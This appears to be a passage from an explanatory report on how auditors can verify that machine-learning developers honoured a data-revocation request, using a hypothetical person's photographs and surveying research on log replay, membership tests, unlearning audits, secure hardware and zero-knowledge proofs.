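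They propose matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and destruction of the model for serious ones. This works for deciding how severely to treat a company, but not for deciding what Hanneke can demand when a model trained lawfully on other people's data produces a fact about her. The reasoning in the World decision partly addresses her case. Citing the EU's highest court, BayLDA treats information as personal data if its content, purpose or effect links it to an identifiable person. By that test, an answer that gives Hanneke's date of birth is personal data whether the model memorised the date or worked it out, so she may have a claim against the answer even when nobody can find the fact in the weights.

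The same reasoning gives her less protection against being recognized. BayLDA ordered the Foundation to erase iris codes but not to change the algorithm that produces them, so the Orb would compute nearly the same code for a person who came back. None of the American or Kenyan orders described here required unlinking either.

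## How could an auditor tell whether revocation worked?

An authority that orders the developer to remove Hanneke's influence could ask for the new model and examine its weights. The weights alone cannot show whether the developer complied, because it could have arrived at the same weights with or without her photographs. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. At each step of training, the developer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how far each would move the weights, and applies the average. Suppose one batch contains a photograph of Hanneke, which would raise a certain weight by 3, and a photograph of a stranger, which would raise it by 1. The average is 2. Photographs of two other strangers that would each raise the weight by 2 give the same average, so the final weight could have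 come from either batch.

A developer could therefore leave its model unchanged and correctly state that someone could have trained the same model without her data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used. The ε in a certificate also describes a procedure and cannot be determined from a single model, so the auditor has to check that the developer ran the certified procedure.

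### Replaying the training log

A developer can document its training in a log that lists the saved weights and the batch used for each step. The auditor repeats the steps and compares the results. The auditor can't expect an exact match, because computers round, and the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. The auditor therefore tolerates small differences. A dishonest developer can try to exploit this by replacing the logged batches that contained Hanneke's photographs with others that would have moved the weights by nearly the same amount.

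Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that forged steps often leave differences several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding does, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of ordinary rounding would notice them. The example above has one weight, but a real forger has to match millions at once, using valid pictures. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds suggesting that records able to stand in for a deleted one are rare. It considers only a single replaced step, so a developer might still deviate at one step and correct for it later.

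A dishonest developer can also cheat without forging the log. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who retrains without the deleted records but picks batches of the remaining data that push the weights in nearly the same direction as the original batches did. Every step in the log then reproduces exactly. The method also passes a check in which people plant marked examples in the training data and later test whether the model still reacts to the mark. Hanneke could not have used that check, because she did not know in advance that the developer would copy her photographs.

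An auditor could prevent this by taking the choice of batches away from the developer. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against the two published methods of choosing them. One of these methods replaces each deleted picture with the most similar remaining picture that has the same label. In a face model the label is the person, so if the developer removes all 40 of Hanneke's photographs, there is no picture left with her label. If it removes only 35, the other five can replace them.

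The log must also belong to the model that the public uses. Zhang and colleagues assume that the auditor can verify this, since replaying the log would otherwise prove nothing. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that certificates should cover the released file as well as the mathematical method. For ridge models, they update the evidence after each deletion instead of rebuilding it, which takes computation that grows with the square of the number of features.

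### What the answers alone reveal

Hanneke has no access to a log. Like most outsiders, she can only question the model, and its answers prove little about whether it has forgotten something. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built deceptive submissions that changed a model's outputs for the records it was asked to forget but left the internal computation behind the original knowledge intact. Output-based tests accepted 97.0% of these submissions when the request covered a whole class, such as one person's identity, and 97.7% when it covered individual records.

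Their own check needs both the original and the altered model, running in an environment where the auditor can read the intermediate numbers. For each requested record, the auditor measures four changes:

- which units respond most strongly
- how far the record's internal representation has moved
- whether it still has the same neighbours
- how well it still fits among examples with the same label.

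Any update shifts all records a little, so the auditor takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained records. The auditor then shuffles records between the two groups many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone produces. To pass, at least two of the four measures must differ by more than chance would explain. The check reached the right verdict for 98.9% of class requests and 94.9% of record requests, and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

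These tests used image classifiers, including one that recognises faces. A pass is good evidence that the developer changed how the model handles Hanneke's records, but the resulting model may still differ from a retrained one. The check also assumes that the environment runs the submitted model faithfully. Goel and colleagues' measure of retained information, which likewise compares both models, is a lower bound. A high value is a clear warning, but the model may retain information even when the value is low.

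### Finding out what chance looks like

Auditors often use membership inference to test deletion. They compare the deleted records with records the model never saw and calculate a score called the AUC. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the score moves towards 0 or 1 as the test separates the two groups. Many evaluators treat a score near 0.5 as proof of forgetting. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this assumption in a case where they knew whether the model had forgotten the records.

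In one study, researchers fine-tuned two language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 records, and chose 200 of these as the records to be forgotten. They then fine-tuned the same base models on only the other 800. A sound test of deletion should score these retrained models at about 0.5. The test they used scored them at 0.474 and 0.473 on research abstracts, but at 0.122 and 0.257 on passages from books. An auditor would have read the book scores as failed deletion, although the developer could not have done better than retraining without the records.

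The comparison was flawed. The "unseen" passages came from a different group of books, chosen because the base model had probably not read them in its original training, so the test was partly separating two kinds of book. When Gulati and Wunder instead used passages from the same source that they had left out of fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They tried this fix on only one of the two models, after seeing the problem, so it supports their explanation for that case only. An auditor could make the same mistake with Hanneke by comparing her running club photographs with studio portraits. The test might then separate outdoor pictures from indoor ones, whatever the developer had done.

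Their audit begins by ruling out such mistakes and then makes several demands on the altered model.

1. Reference: the auditor runs the membership test on retrained models. If the average score falls outside 0.45 to 0.55, the auditor discards the comparison and judges no method by it.
2. Calibration: the auditor measures how far a model moves when nobody deletes anything, by repeating the original training with new random numbers and by running a routine update.
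3. Membership: the altered model must score between 0.45 and 0.55.
4. Targeted shift: its error on the deleted records must move at least half as far as retraining would move it. Its error on the retained records may move by at most a fifth of that distance.
5. Usefulness: perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, may rise by at most 10% on retained and on fresh records.

The model must pass the last three tests together, in each of three training runs, without a numerical breakdown.

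Suppose the error on Hanneke's records was 2.0 before the request and retraining raises it to 2.4, an increase of 0.4. An altered model with an error of 2.3 has achieved three quarters of that increase, which is enough. But if its error on everyone else's records has risen from 2.0 to 2.1, that is a quarter of 0.4, and the model fails. It also fails on usefulness, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the error, so a rise of 0.1 in error increases perplexity by 10.5%.

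Repeating the training with new random numbers moved the error on the deleted records by less than 1% of the distance. A routine update on 200 new records moved it by 13% on the abstracts and 6% on the books, so a small shift may come from ordinary maintenance.

On the abstracts, where the comparison was sound, Gulati and Wunder tried three approximate methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, negative preference optimisation, and SCRUB, which trains a student model to match the original on retained data and differ from it on deleted data. No setting of any method met all the criteria at once, but the retrained model always did. Gradient ascent changed too little at low strengths and ruined the model at high ones. A ruined model easily passes a membership test because it treats all records alike. In one series of seven strengths, four produced models that scored near chance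 on membership, but their average perplexity on retained records had risen by factors between 13 and 49 million.

Averages can also mislead. One setting met the limits for targeted shift and usefulness on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

This result comes from tests of two small models with one resource-efficient form of fine-tuning and a limited range of settings, so larger models or other settings might do better. The audit also requires enough computing power to retrain at least occasionally. Gulati and Wunder would retrain to validate the test, not for every request. The developer could run such an audit if it added Hanneke's photographs in a late, limited stage of training, but it could hardly do so if they were part of a large model's original training. In that case, an outsider would also have no sound baseline for chance-level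 results.

### When deletions are rare

An inspector might also want to know which people a developer has actually removed. As with membership tests, most flags can be wrong when the cases are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,100 people had their records deleted, or one for every hundred others. A test that detects 80% of deletions and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others flags 80 people correctly and 500 wrongly. Only 80 of the 580 flags, or 14%, are right. In general, precision is:

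π × t / (π × t + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the share of deleted records, t is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves ten wrong flags and raises precision to 89%.

Gulati and Wunder found the same effect with much better tests. Their two best detectors compare the model before and after deletion, and they ranked deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly (AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999). But with one deleted record for every hundred others, they project that only 37% to 79% of flagged records would actually have been deleted. The faster detector takes 0.067 seconds per record on one graphics card, so checking all 10,100 people would take about eleven minutes. Tests that use only the new model need half as much compute but rank records less well.

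Good average results can hide failures for people whose records are easy to recognise. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore attacks vulnerable records one by one. After unlearning by a form of gradient ascent, the attacks detected at least 20% of the targeted images at a false positive rate of 1%, and up to 54% of targeted seven-token text sequences. The paper also tests separately whether an outsider can tell a removed record from one that was never in the training data, and whether the model treats the record as a retrained model would. A single score blurs these two questions. If Hanneke's photographs are unusual, she needs both answers for her own records.

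### Testing the procedure by running it

If an auditor can audit only the procedure, they can run it many times. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses such runs to calculate a lower bound on ε. In each run, the auditor tosses a coin to choose one of two batches of records, A or B, and adds it to the training data. The developer's method trains a model and then removes that batch. The auditor examines the result and guesses which batch was added.

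If the method works perfectly, the guesses are right half the time. If they are right 95% of the time, the odds of a correct guess are 19 to 1. Under a guarantee of ε, each model's probabilities can differ from the retrained reference's by a factor of at most e^ε, so the two models' probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε). That means e^(2ε) must be at least 19 and ε at least 1.47, before allowing for luck. Real audits use more batches, because a correct guess among many combinations can show a much larger ε.

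The lower bounds on ε for certified methods, including the one by Koloskova and colleagues, were very small and consistent with their guarantees. Methods without a proof, such as gradient ascent on the forget set or further training on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50 or 60. At 50, the two probabilities could differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is too loose a guarantee to protect anyone. A small lower bound is less conclusive because a better guesser might find a larger one. The main test also sets δ to zero, and the developer must be willing to let the auditor train and unlearn repeatedly.

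### Evidence for the provider and clues for outsiders

A deletion that is easy to demonstrate may also be easy to notice. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) measures these two properties separately. The provider has both the original model and the new one, and calculates how much less likely the new one makes each answer. If the original model gives each word of an answer about Hanneke a probability of 0.9 and the new one gives it 0.09, the gap is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. For a person whose data was retained, the gap should be close to 0. The deletion is auditable if the gap separates the data requested for deletion from the retained data. Leakage is how well an outsider, who sees only the new model's answers, can tell that something was removed.

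One study scored eleven unlearning methods on auditability, leakage, forgetting and retained knowledge, using questions about fictitious authors. None met all four criteria. DPO was the only method that preserved the rest of the model's knowledge, but outsiders could detect what it had removed. NPO, PDU and UNDIAL failed only on retained knowledge. CEU kept outsiders from detecting what it had removed, but it forgot too little and gave the provider no usable evidence of removal. Some of these results depend on the model. The study's summary lists RMU as failing on retained knowledge, but RMU scored 0.99 out of 1 on that criterion with an eight-billion-parameter model.

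Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the new model until the gap for deleted answers reaches 6, so the original model assigns each word about 400 times the probability that the new model does. This gives the provider evidence of deletion but also makes the deletion easier for outsiders to detect. For CEU, an outsider's advantage rose from 0.11 to 0.26, on a scale where 0.5 is perfect detection. The second stage hides the gap again by drafting every answer with the original model. The new model only checks the draft, and if the gap is too large, the system discards the draft and writes another without the words that caused the gap.

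With the larger model and a tenth of the authors removed, the average score for resistance to outsiders rose from 0.753 to 0.993, and retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955. On news articles, where the deleted and retained texts overlap more, retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

By the definitions used here, this is output suppression, because the model trained on Hanneke's data still writes the answers, and the developer has to keep it for as long as the service runs. An authority that accepted the gap as proof of erasure would be approving a system that still uses that model. The evidence is also circular, since the developer trains the new model to produce exactly the gap that the audit measures. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained the weights might use the gap to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsuitable for published models.

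### Provenance, secure hardware and proofs

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider controls the training data, the updates, the logs and the final model. Better evidence therefore has to come from records or hardware the provider cannot easily alter.

An auditor first needs to know which records to look for. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents software that computes a fingerprint of each training record as a developer writes it to disk and links the record to its source and authors. When an author withdraws, the software lists the matching records. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting by record removed 1.3 times as much data as necessary, while deleting whole datasets would have removed 101 times as much as necessary. The tracking slowed data processing by 1.3% to 4.0% in one common toolkit and by 2.1% to 19.0% in another.

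This only partly solves Hanneke's problem, because the software tracks who made a record, not whom it depicts. It would credit the running club photographs of her to the photographer. It passes on authorship only when the source already records it. An auditor should also check the software's archive, because the command that deletes a person's lines from a file has an option to restore them.

Secure hardware can show an auditor which program processed the records. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that protects a computation from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that using protected graphics processors slows a model with eight billion weights by less than 7% when it answers questions, and slows larger models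 hardly at all. Developers can also train models on these processors, but the figure doesn't cover training. The auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and often a cloud operator as well.

Many developers still have older graphics processors without this protection, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that training a large model entirely inside an ordinary protected processor is often impractical. Its method keeps the model, the random numbers and the checking program inside the protected processor, sends the heavy calculation to an unprotected graphics processor, and repeats a random sample of the steps to check the results. If the protected processor repeats 1% of the steps and the developer cheated on 400, one for each of Hanneke's forty photographs in each of ten passes through the data, the chance that the check misses all of them is 0.99^400, or about 2%. If the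 developer cheated on only ten steps, the chance is about 90%.

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the data or the weights, and without having to trust the hardware. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) lists proof size, communication and delay as obstacles for large models. The resources currently needed depend heavily on what the developer wants to prove. In *ZK-APEX*, by Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), a phone proves that it applied a prescribed edit to its personalised model, setting certain weights to zero and adjusting others to compensate. For an image model, the proof takes about two hours, less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory and about 400 megabytes of storage.

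Maheri and colleagues estimate that their two-hour proof is more than ten million times faster than verification based on retraining, which implies over 2,000 years for the alternative. At the 27 requests a day of the earlier example, one machine would still need 54 hours of proving per day unless the developer combined requests. The proof covers only the edit, so Maheri and colleagues use experiments to test whether the edit removes a person's influence.

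Neither an attestation nor a proof shows that the list of Hanneke's photographs was complete or that the developer destroyed the old model, so an inspector still has to check both.

### The privacy of people who did not ask

Removing one person's data can expose others. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran a membership test on image models before and after retraining them without some of the data. On one dataset, the test correctly identified 72.3% of the retained pictures as training data before retraining and 83.4% after, and the share also rose on the other three datasets. This is incomplete evidence of greater exposure, because the share would also rise if the test labeled more pictures as training data regardless of whether they were.

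Fu and colleagues' own attack compares the two models and sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. It was 95.6% accurate on a system trained in shards. They also tried three defences, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain the effect in *Dual-View Inference Attack*. When a model's training data change, its confidence stays high on pictures it trained on and shifts more on pictures it didn't. If one picture's score falls from 0.97 to 0.96 after a deletion and another's falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the first was more likely in the training data. They prove that access to the models from before and after the deletion reveals extra information exactly when the size of the change differs between the two groups of pictures. The attacker in their scenario requests a deletion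 and then queries both versions, supposedly to check that it worked.

Hanneke therefore should not receive both models, although many of the stronger checks require them. An auditor bound to secrecy could compare them on her behalf. The comparison would give the auditor clues about who else had asked to leave, although it would also flag many people who had not. The developer must keep the old model, with her influence still in it, until the comparison is finished. The auditor should then watch the developer destroy it.

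### Matching the test to the request

To check unlinking at the employer's door, which tests of influence removal cannot do, an auditor enrols Hanneke again from a new photograph and counts how often the system matches her. A few failures are enough to show that somebody altered the encoder, but it takes more to show that the encoder rarely recognises her. If the true match rate were 5%, 59 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so 59 failures in a row are reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. To show in the same way that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 failures in a row. Each attempt needs photographs from separate occasions, and few people could supply enough, so the auditor may have to test a group of volunteers and accept the average.

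The same arithmetic applies to questions about her date of birth, provided that the auditor's questions resemble those a determined stranger would ask.

| Sense of revocation | Suitable test | What the auditor needs | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reissue | Present the old token at every site; run the unlinkability measure on old and new templates | Old and new templates, with keys | A better way of comparing templates; a leaked embedding |
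| Record deletion | Compare with a copy of the data obtained before the request; search index files, archives and backups | Access to storage; provenance records | Copies held elsewhere |
| Influence removal | Replay or attest retraining without the data; otherwise use the audit by Gulati and Wunder or repeated runs, with the Forgetting-Rank for small groups | Training data, logs or both models, and computing power | Photographs that nobody listed; other copies of the old model |
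| Output suppression | Ask by name, by face, in reverse and through relatives, in many wordings | Ordinary access; the weights too if the developer publishes them | Anyone who can bypass the filter |
| Unlinking | Repeat enrolment with new photographs, singly and averaged; measure the footprint on other people | Photographs from separate occasions; raw scores | Other encoders and old copies of this one |
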